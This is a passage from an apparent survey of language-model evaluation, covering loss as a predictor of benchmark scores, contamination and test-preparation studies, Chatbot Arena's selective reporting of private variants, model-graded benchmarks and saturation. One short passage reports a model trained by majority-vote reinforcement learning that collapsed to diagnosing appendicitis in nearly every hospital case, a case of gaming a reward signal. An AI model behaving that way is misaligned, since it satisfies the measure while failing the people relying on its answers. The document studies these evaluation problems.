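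*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in a real model, OLMo-1B. The developers of this openly available billion-parameter model released copies saved at many points during pretraining, and Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these copies to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining were always better. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard question-answering benchmarks. It was no better than a copy with half as much pretraining.

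The released copies also differed in their learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes, so Springer and colleagues trained their own small models without this difference. They added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights and found that perplexity rose more in models that had been pretrained for longer. At first, longer pretraining improved the model more than it increased this fragility, but eventually the fragility grew faster. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Gentler fine-tuning reduced the damage but could limit how much the model learned.

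These results do not establish that the effect occurs in large models. Springer and colleagues did not observe it in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The effect also seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that further pretraining helped. The two studies used very different text and adapted the models differently, and neither explains the other's result. In both studies, the pretraining loss did not predict the difference in performance.

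### Evidence that loss is a good predictor

Despite these problems, loss predicts average benchmark scores well across ordinary models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared 31 public base models, which have had pretraining but no later training. The models came from different organisations and had different tokenizers, architectures and training data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues measured the models' bits per character on recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, chosen to reduce the chance that the models had already seen them. They then scored the models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

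The correlation between average bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93. A straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of 3.1 points, about as much as rewording a prompt can change a score. Correlations were also strong for single benchmarks, at −0.95 for TriviaQA, a quiz, and −0.89 for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and professional subjects.

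The relationship was much weaker when the text did not match the task, as when Huang and colleagues used web pages to predict mathematics scores, or code to predict general knowledge. They also left three Qwen models out of the mathematics calculation, because those models appeared to have seen some of the benchmark questions in training and scored higher than their loss predicted. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to relate loss to ability, but someone who did not know which models to leave out would find a weaker correlation. An error of 3.1 points is small relative to the differences among models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but too large to decide between two similarly capable models.

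In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) controlled the comparison more tightly by training more than 30 models of different sizes with the same data mixture, tokenizer and architecture. Models with equal loss had almost equal scores on 12 tasks, whether they reached that loss with more parameters or more training. For the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, the correlation between loss and score was −0.99 on both TriviaQA and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

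The results on four harder tests were different. On MMLU, accuracy stayed at about 25%, the score expected from guessing, until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. The same happened at nearly the same loss on a Chinese exam and on school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. Scoring answers as right or wrong could have hidden gradual progress, so Du and colleagues also looked at the probability the models gave to the correct exam answers, but the threshold remained. A developer whose models all had losses above the threshold would have seen perplexity improve steadily without any improvement in exam scores.

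### Why the relationship breaks down

Such thresholds are one reason predictions for individual tasks often fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Performance improved smoothly along the expected curve as the loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

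Studies of the same task sometimes found different patterns too. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one set of models improved smoothly and another did not, although they shared some training data. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too small a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues therefore describe scaling laws for tasks as unreliable under current practice, and leave open whether better methods could make them reliable.

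This contradicts the −0.93 less than it seems to. Huang and colleagues averaged over tasks, matched the text to the subject and included only well-trained models, on the grounds that weak ones give noisy results. Lourie and colleagues looked at one task at a time and did not select cases where a relationship was likely. Researchers can rely on Huang and colleagues' result to estimate roughly how capable a new base model is, but they should expect forecasts of a particular ability from small models to fail fairly often.

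Training data explain much of the remaining disagreement. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) examined more than 6,000 model checkpoints. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, then changed one part of the training at a time. Changing the model's size, training settings or even architecture left the points on nearly the same curve, while changing the training data moved them to a new one. This resembles the image results, where varied training data improved effective robustness but changes to the model did not.

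A fall in perplexity is therefore likely to bring the usual gain on other tasks if it comes from a better architecture, but it may not if it comes from different data. *Small-Scale Experiments* calls the first pattern the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and relies on it to compare model designs trained on the same data. However, the pattern concerns loss, not the number of correct answers. One of the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, even though its loss on the correct answers followed the curve.

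### A general factor across benchmarks

If perplexity predicts many benchmark scores at once, those scores must also predict one another. Researchers measure how well they do so using methods from intelligence testing, such as principal component analysis, which finds the single weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), that sum captured 79.4% of the variation among leading models, and the second component was no larger than chance would produce. The figures imply a set of 12 benchmarks, in which case the sum would capture this share if every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of about 0.78.

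*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by Ilić and Gignac, had found something similar in weaker models. It used public leaderboard results to look for a general factor like the one psychologists find in human test scores. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the statistical model that fit had a general factor behind every benchmark and a second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Ilić and Gignac could not fit an acceptable model with a separate factor for each kind of ability. A language model's size explained about 25% of the variation in the general factor.

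A strong common factor makes models easier to compare. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models and benchmarks on one numerical scale to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks and to track progress after a benchmark becomes too easy. A single scale summarizes performance well to the extent that models better at one task are usually better at the others.

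The factor might be an ability that all the tasks need, such as reasoning, but it could also arise without one. Suppose the benchmarks have no skill in common, and each developer divides its effort evenly among them. Developers with more money, data and computing power will then score higher on everything. If differences in total effort account for four times as much of the variation in each score as everything else combined, every pair of benchmarks will have a correlation of 0.8, and the first principal component of 12 benchmarks will account for 82% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge this difficulty in their title, where they ask whether the factor indicates "artificial general intelligence or achievement". In psychology, achievement means what someone has been taught.

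If benchmark scores rise together because of a shared ability rather than shared training targets, that ability should also help on a task that no developer has trained for. Correlations among popular benchmarks can't distinguish between these explanations, because developers know about all of them. Experiments that change a model's training are more informative. Huang and colleagues cite one in which extra training on multiple-choice questions raised a model's scores on tests such as MMLU by more than 10 points but left its TriviaQA score unchanged, even though the two kinds of score normally rise together.

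## Controlled tests of contamination and test preparation in language models

The designer of a benchmark used to supply both the training set and the test set. Language model developers now choose their own training data, often without releasing it, while other people write the tests and often post them online (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*). A developer that trains on much of the web can therefore include test questions by accident. It may also store the questions that testers send to its model and train on them later. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues looked at the main models of 30 developers in 2024 and found that only nine developers had disclosed enough for outsiders to judge the overlap between training and test data.

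Developers often try to remove contamination by deleting training documents that share long runs of words with a benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists earlier findings that this can fail, for instance when a document paraphrases the questions or when someone has derived a new dataset from the benchmark.

Developers can prepare a model for a test without training it on leaked questions. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers trained a classifier to predict which documents most resemble benchmark examples, then kept only the top-scoring 10% of the text for pretraining. New questions of the same kind can reveal that a model has memorised the old ones, but they may not reveal this sort of preparation, because a model prepared for that kind of question should do well on both sets.

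### Fresh mathematics problems

OpenAI's GSM8K (2021) contains about 8,500 school mathematics problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a matching set, GSM1k, without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to produce a new one with a given number of steps. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers differed. The team also matched the size of the answers to GSM8K's, since models have more trouble with large numbers. After these steps, 1,205 of the 2,108 problems remained.

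The matching seems to have worked better than it did for ImageNetV2. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, and random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 of the new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

The models with the largest drops still scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. For a model with 80% accuracy, luck in the choice of problems could explain a gap of about 3 points, so a small gap for one model means little. But nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, and luck is unlikely to explain that. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop.

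Zhang, Da and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, as a rough sign of whether it had seen that text in training. This probability had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop in accuracy. Math-Shepherd, one of the models with the most inflated scores, assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had used a reward model trained on synthetic solutions, which may have passed on the correct reasoning without the questions. The Llemma models showed the opposite pattern, with scores that were not inflated even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Contamination was therefore probably only part of the cause, and a small amount of it did not always inflate scores.

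A model with an inflated score could still solve problems it had not memorized. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. Most models did worse on the altered versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original and altered problems. A model that had memorised an answer would fail when the numbers changed, but new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so not all of the drop is evidence of memorisation. When the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, accuracy fell by as much as 65%. This was a stress test rather than a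 test of contamination, since a model with no memory of GSM8K could be misled in the same way.

These results are for models from 2024. In June of that year, top models already had reported scores above 95% on GSM8K, which left little room for either test to distinguish later models.

### Problems dated after training

Another approach compares a model's performance on problems published before and after its training data end. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built *LiveCodeBench* from programming contest problems with known publication dates. A DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems that the contest site LeetCode published from September 2023 onwards, just after the model's training data ended. GPT-4o's performance dropped on problems from November 2023, close to its own cut-off. If the contests had simply become harder, both models' performance should have dropped at the same time.

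Zhang, Klyman and colleagues cite a cruder example from Codeforces, another contest site. OpenAI had reported strong results for GPT-4 on Codeforces problems and said there was no contamination. An outside check found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems tested and none of the more recent ones.

### SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model must change the code of one of 12 open-source Python projects to resolve a real bug report or feature request. It succeeds if its code passes hidden tests taken from the change that the project's own developers made. Many tasks turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Model developers soon quoted scores on it with most major releases.

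OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to problems that the description left out.

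The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Much of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in tasks that a good programmer could fail.

A model can pass such a task if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description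 for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's identification number.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not measure how much their scores gained. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the gain by removing the tasks its researchers judged contaminated. The scores of the ten top entries then fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, for example from 75% to 66%. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, the relative drop exceeded 20% for all ten, compared with less than 10% on shorter tasks. The researchers infer that models rely more on memory when a task is hard. However, the longer tasks make up less than a tenth of the benchmark, and scores would also fall if the removed tasks were easier than the others in their group.

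Comparison with unfamiliar code helps separate memory from good guessing. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), an earlier experiment found that models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time on code outside it. The 53% suggests that much of what looks like recall is inference from the wording of the task.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI's probes had found less contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The next day, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 of the benchmark's tasks. The most common fault was lenient tests that barely checked the requested feature, and in one case the tests required incorrect code.

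In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. The audit concerned faulty tasks rather than contamination, so new tasks collected in the same way would probably have had the same faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that OpenAI named no replacement this time and instead called for purpose-written benchmarks by experienced software developers.

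Some developers still use the older benchmark, SWE-bench, with adjustments. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened several versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and excluded the suspect problems from its headline scores.

### Renewing the test

If published questions stop being a good test, a benchmark's owner can keep replacing them. Dynabench, which Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues introduced in 2021, did this in adversarial rounds. People tried to write questions that a current model would get wrong, and other people checked that the questions were fair. Researchers could then train a better model on the collected questions and start another round against it.

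Nie, Williams and colleagues had already used this method for *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which, like HANS, tests natural language inference. A model trained on data from all three rounds scored about 74% on the first round's test questions, 49% on the second's and 44% on the third's. The writers had to fool a stronger model in each round, so the scores fell because the questions were harder. The difficulty also depended on which model the writers had tried to fool, as it did with ImageNet-A.

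Tests renewed on a schedule avoid that dependence. LiveBench, for example, adds new questions at regular intervals, and LiveCodeBench can add new contest problems as they appear. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out that continual renewal costs money, may not be feasible in every field, and makes progress over time hard to interpret. Suppose one model scores 70% on the spring questions and a newer one scores 75% on the autumn questions. The newer model may be better, or the autumn questions may be easier. The test's owner can check by running the old model on the autumn questions, but only if that model is still available and its developer has not updated it. Keeping some questions in both rounds would also link the scores, but those questions would have more time to leak.

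Keeping the questions private instead makes everyone else rely on the owner's word that they are sound. Zhang, Da and colleagues tried to limit this problem by promising to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three independent open models reached 95% on it.

None of these remedies deals with test preparation, because new questions of a familiar type still favour whoever has practised that type most.

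### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found a way to measure its effect. They compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Around the end of 2023, developers had begun to describe practices such as adding instructions and question-and-answer text to pretraining, so the researchers split the models at November 2023 and fitted

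accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above the guessing rate r, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computing power. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

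The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones only a little, and θ became small and statistically insignificant. When the researchers fine-tuned only the older models, these outperformed their untuned versions by about as much as the newer models had. Fine-tuning every model also changed their ranking. On GSM8K, models moved 7.7 places on average, and one moved 21.

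A further experiment suggests that practice, rather than leaked questions, caused the newer models' lead on MMLU. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are normally scored by checking which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this method, but they were well ahead when the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D and asked for a letter. Switching MMLU from lettered options to continuation scoring removed their lead. Memorised questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models' advantage apparently came from being better at answering multiple-choice questions, not from greater knowledge.

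This also casts some doubt on the thresholds described earlier, where MMLU accuracy stayed at the guessing rate until a model's loss was low enough. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, models began to beat guessing with about a sixteenth of the computing power they had needed before, so the apparent threshold partly reflected when models learned the test format.

### Agreement between benchmarks

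Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training set before testing it. They measured how well the rankings agreed by Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

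| Rankings compared | τ without preparation | τ after the same preparation |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks, average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) with the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Perplexity on new text with the benchmarks | 0.48 | 0.74 |

If there are no ties, the rise from 0.52 to 0.76 means two benchmarks agree on 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. The general factor also became stronger, with the first principal component accounting for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. Uneven preparation had therefore obscured part of what the benchmarks have in common. The component also rises with pretraining compute, so it may reflect little more than the scale of training.

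The results probably overstate the agreement slightly. The researchers left out six benchmarks with anomalies in fine-tuning, such as little improvement in many of the models. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and rankings are more likely to agree when models differ that much in size. The study also included only models that outsiders can fine-tune, which excludes many commercial ones.

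The method measures what the researchers call a model's potential, which can help a company choose a model to train further. Someone who will use the model without further training still needs the ordinary score.

Equal preparation might also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a benchmark as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the organiser tunes every model before the test, there is exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and in it the benchmark ranks the models by their underlying quality.

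### Preparation without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training set. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, need only one question with a known answer. They use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to train the model on that question until it has learned the format. The model then answers each of the benchmark's other questions many times, and the training rewards the most common answer without checking it against the correct one.

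After Wang and Heckel trained models on the test questions, the rank correlation between GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark, MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. To check for overfitting, they also trained models on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same.

The single worked example can be essential. On a benchmark of hospital cases, a small model trained without it learned to give consistent answers by diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of them. Majority voting also does not suit programming, because two correct programs may look quite different.

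Wang and Heckel also tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better about mathematics. In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had led the original by an average of 27 points, but the lead almost vanished once every model had received the new training. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the lead of a fine-tuned small Llama model over the original shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. The original Llama had scored only 0.6%, probably because it failed to give answers in the expected form. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent advantage.

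Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But they prepared the models with several hundred steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training whose benefits they question. Equal scores afterwards could mean that the earlier fine-tuning had added no real ability, or that the preparation gave the original models the same ability.

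The same doubt applies to the 19-point lead on GSM8K. Someone who works through 600,000 mathematics problems has prepared for a mathematics test and has probably also become better at mathematics. If newer models had trained on similar problems during pretraining, they really were better at such problems when they were released, even though older models could catch up with little extra training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to train.

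For MMLU, changing the format could separate skill at multiple choice from knowledge of the subjects. School mathematics has no equally simple check, because solving the practice problems takes the same skill as solving the test problems. A better check would be a task that needs the same mathematics but that nobody had practised, such as finding the mistake in someone else's solution.

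## Leaderboard records: selective reporting and saturation

The experiments on contamination and test preparation required access to the models, and often the ability to retrain them. Someone choosing a model usually sees only a leaderboard of scores published by developers or organisers. Chance, selective publication and the way a benchmark combines its tasks can all change the ranking, even if every test question is sound and no model has seen any of them before.

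### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for rating players from the results of their matches. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

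where A and B are the two models' scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51%. Visitors write new prompts every day, so a developer can't simply memorise the questions.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million of these contests. They found that some developers could test many unreleased versions of a model and publish the score of only one. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs. The later conference version adds that Meta made one model public, which ranked second.

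Publishing only the best score among several variants leads to regressional failure, even if the variants are equally good. With 27 such variants and normally distributed errors, the highest score is on average about two standard errors too high. If each variant receives 3,000 votes and wins about half of them, the standard error is roughly 6.3 points, so the best score would be about 13 points too high.

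Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the site's operator, LMArena, points out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer with two entries can publish whichever scores higher. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

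The two sides disagree mainly about how large the gain is. LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, close to the calculation above, and that the gain fades as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which Singh and colleagues assumed.

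If the variants really differ, most of the gain isn't measurement error. The developer releases the version that voters like best, and LMArena thinks it is good for a benchmark to help developers find it. But a competitor with a single entry never had this choice, so the ranking partly reflects how many versions each company could try. LMArena says that any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle, but Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew this. LMArena had first replied that it publishes only the score of the released model. The software developer Simon Willison found this reply disappointing because it did not address companies using scores to choose which model to release and leaving the other scores unpublished.

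Developers also receive visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined and 8.9% for 41 fully open-source ones. LMArena puts the share of open models at 40.9%, close to the 38.6% that the two open groups add up to. LMArena says it deliberately shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

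Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data help by fine-tuning a model on mixtures with different amounts of them. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a language model, not by voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data improves performance on similar tests, but it doesn't show how many places a developer would gain on the real leaderboard.

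Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The paper acknowledges that many of its authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. It recommended that LMArena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to about three variants at a time. For developers that had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena instead planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes gradually remove the effect of luck on the score, because nobody used them to choose the model, but developers that test more versions still have the advantage of having more to choose from.

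### Models as judges

Human votes take time and money to collect, so many benchmarks, such as ArenaHard, use a language model to grade answers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) examines how far such a judge can replace human experts.

Dorner and colleagues showed that even a fairly accurate judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge model correctly answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge agrees with A on 95 questions, including 15 that both get wrong, but with B on only 85, so it ranks A first even though B is more accurate. Real models do not overlap this neatly, but when they graded the ten leading models on the exam benchmark MMLU against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79%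 accurate, the order changed considerably.

A judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time could still overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by the same amount, so a high rate of agreement does not ensure accurate scores.

Researchers can correct this bias by having experts grade a random sample of the answers. Suppose the judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers, and on 500 that experts also graded, it passes 4 percentage points more than they do. The corrected estimate is 78%. It is right on average, but the 4-point correction comes from only 500 answers and is itself uncertain. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, a judge can reduce the number of expert grades needed by a factor of at most

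1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. If the judge is no more accurate at grading than the tested model is at the task, ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most 2. A benchmark that would need 1,000 expert grades still needs at least 500, however many grades the judge supplies. In experiments with models from 2024 the saving was often much smaller.

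This limit is mathematical, so it still applies to better judges if the models they grade have improved as much. It matters most for new leading models, which are often better than any available judge. A larger saving is possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong model grades a much weaker one.

### Combining many tasks into one ranking

Many leaderboards combine dozens of tasks. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting therefore applies to benchmarks that use only each task's ranking of the models. No such benchmark can at once handle every possible set of task rankings, rank one model above another whenever every task does, prevent any single task from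 deciding the overall ranking, and keep the order of two models independent of which other models are included.

Benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat one another violate the last condition. The table adapts Zhang and Hardt's example, with nine tasks and a fourth model, D, added later.

| Number of tasks | Order before D joins | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
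| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D joins, A and B are tied, with 10 wins each in 18 comparisons. Afterwards, B leads A by 19 wins to 16 in 27 comparisons each, although the order of A and B has not changed on any task.

Averaging the scores avoids this problem but gives more influence to tasks on which scores vary widely. Suppose model A scores 80% and 60% on two yes-or-no tasks, and model B scores 70% and 66%. A has the higher average, 70% to 68%. If half of the first task's labels were replaced with random ones, A's score on it would fall to about 65% and B's to about 60%. A would still be better at that task, but B would now have the higher average, 63% to 62.5%.

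Zhang and Hardt searched for the changes of this sort that would disturb existing rankings most. Across the benchmarks that average scores, rankings could move further when the tasks disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.96. The changes could reverse 54% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had varied tasks, compared with 11% on GLUE, a set of fairly similar language tasks. These are worst cases, and some involve replacing nearly all of a task's labels. When at least half of the labels on every task had to stay intact, 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still switch.

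A benchmark with varied tasks covers more abilities, but its overall ranking depends more on how the organiser weights the tasks. Tasks rank models differently partly because some models are better prepared for a given task than others, since rankings agreed much better in the experiments that fine-tuned every model on each task first. The remaining disagreement may reflect real differences in ability, which a single ranking hides.

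A developer can also exploit the weighting by preparing only for selected tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) measures a leaderboard's resistance to this manipulation by the smallest number of datasets a developer must train on to reach first place. It proves that the manipulation is NP-hard when the leaderboard ranks models by average win rate, so no known fast method works in every case. This offers weak protection in practice, because a developer may face an easy case or settle for an imperfect plan.

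### How many benchmarks are saturated?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that the benchmark appears to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, they call the benchmark stagnant.

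Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m )

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The denominator of R is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, with m as the sample size. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the error, and an index near 0 means the top models are well separated. Normally m would be the number of test items, n, but Akhtar and colleagues use √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost always appear unsaturated.

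The choice of m can change how saturated a benchmark is judged to be. Suppose the top score is 0.90 and the fifth is 0.88 on a test with 2,500 items. With m = √2,500 = 50, R is 0.32 and the index is 0.90, which Akhtar and colleagues class as very high saturation. With m = 2,500, R is 2.26 and the index is 0.006, which they class as very low.

By their index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). When they repeated the calculation with m = n, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% kept the same label. The study is therefore better evidence for how the benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

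Akhtar and colleagues identify a benchmark's age and the size of its test set as the most consistent predictors of saturation. They found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. The effect of test size is partly built into the formula for the index. With 250,000 items instead of 2,500, the same scores of 0.90 and 0.88 would give an index of 0.36 instead of 0.90. A larger test does measure small differences more precisely, but the correlation is not evidence that it is harder for models to catch up with one another on larger tests.

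They also found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, and advise against relying on secrecy alone to prevent it. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Even if keeping a test private lowered the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, at least two of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time.

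### What pass-or-fail scoring discards

When a benchmark saturates, developers usually move to a harder one, which makes progress difficult to follow. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined 57 model cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. It found that only a third of the results for agents were comparable with those of the same developer's previous leading model. For the rest, the benchmark, its version, the selection of tasks or the harness (the software around the model) had changed.

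Dong and colleagues argue that much saturation comes from pass-or-fail scoring rather than from tasks that have become too easy. On SWE-bench Verified, neighbouring agents in the top ten typically differed by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, or one or two of its 500 tasks. Strengthened tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, and rescoring reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours on this leaderboard is mostly noise.

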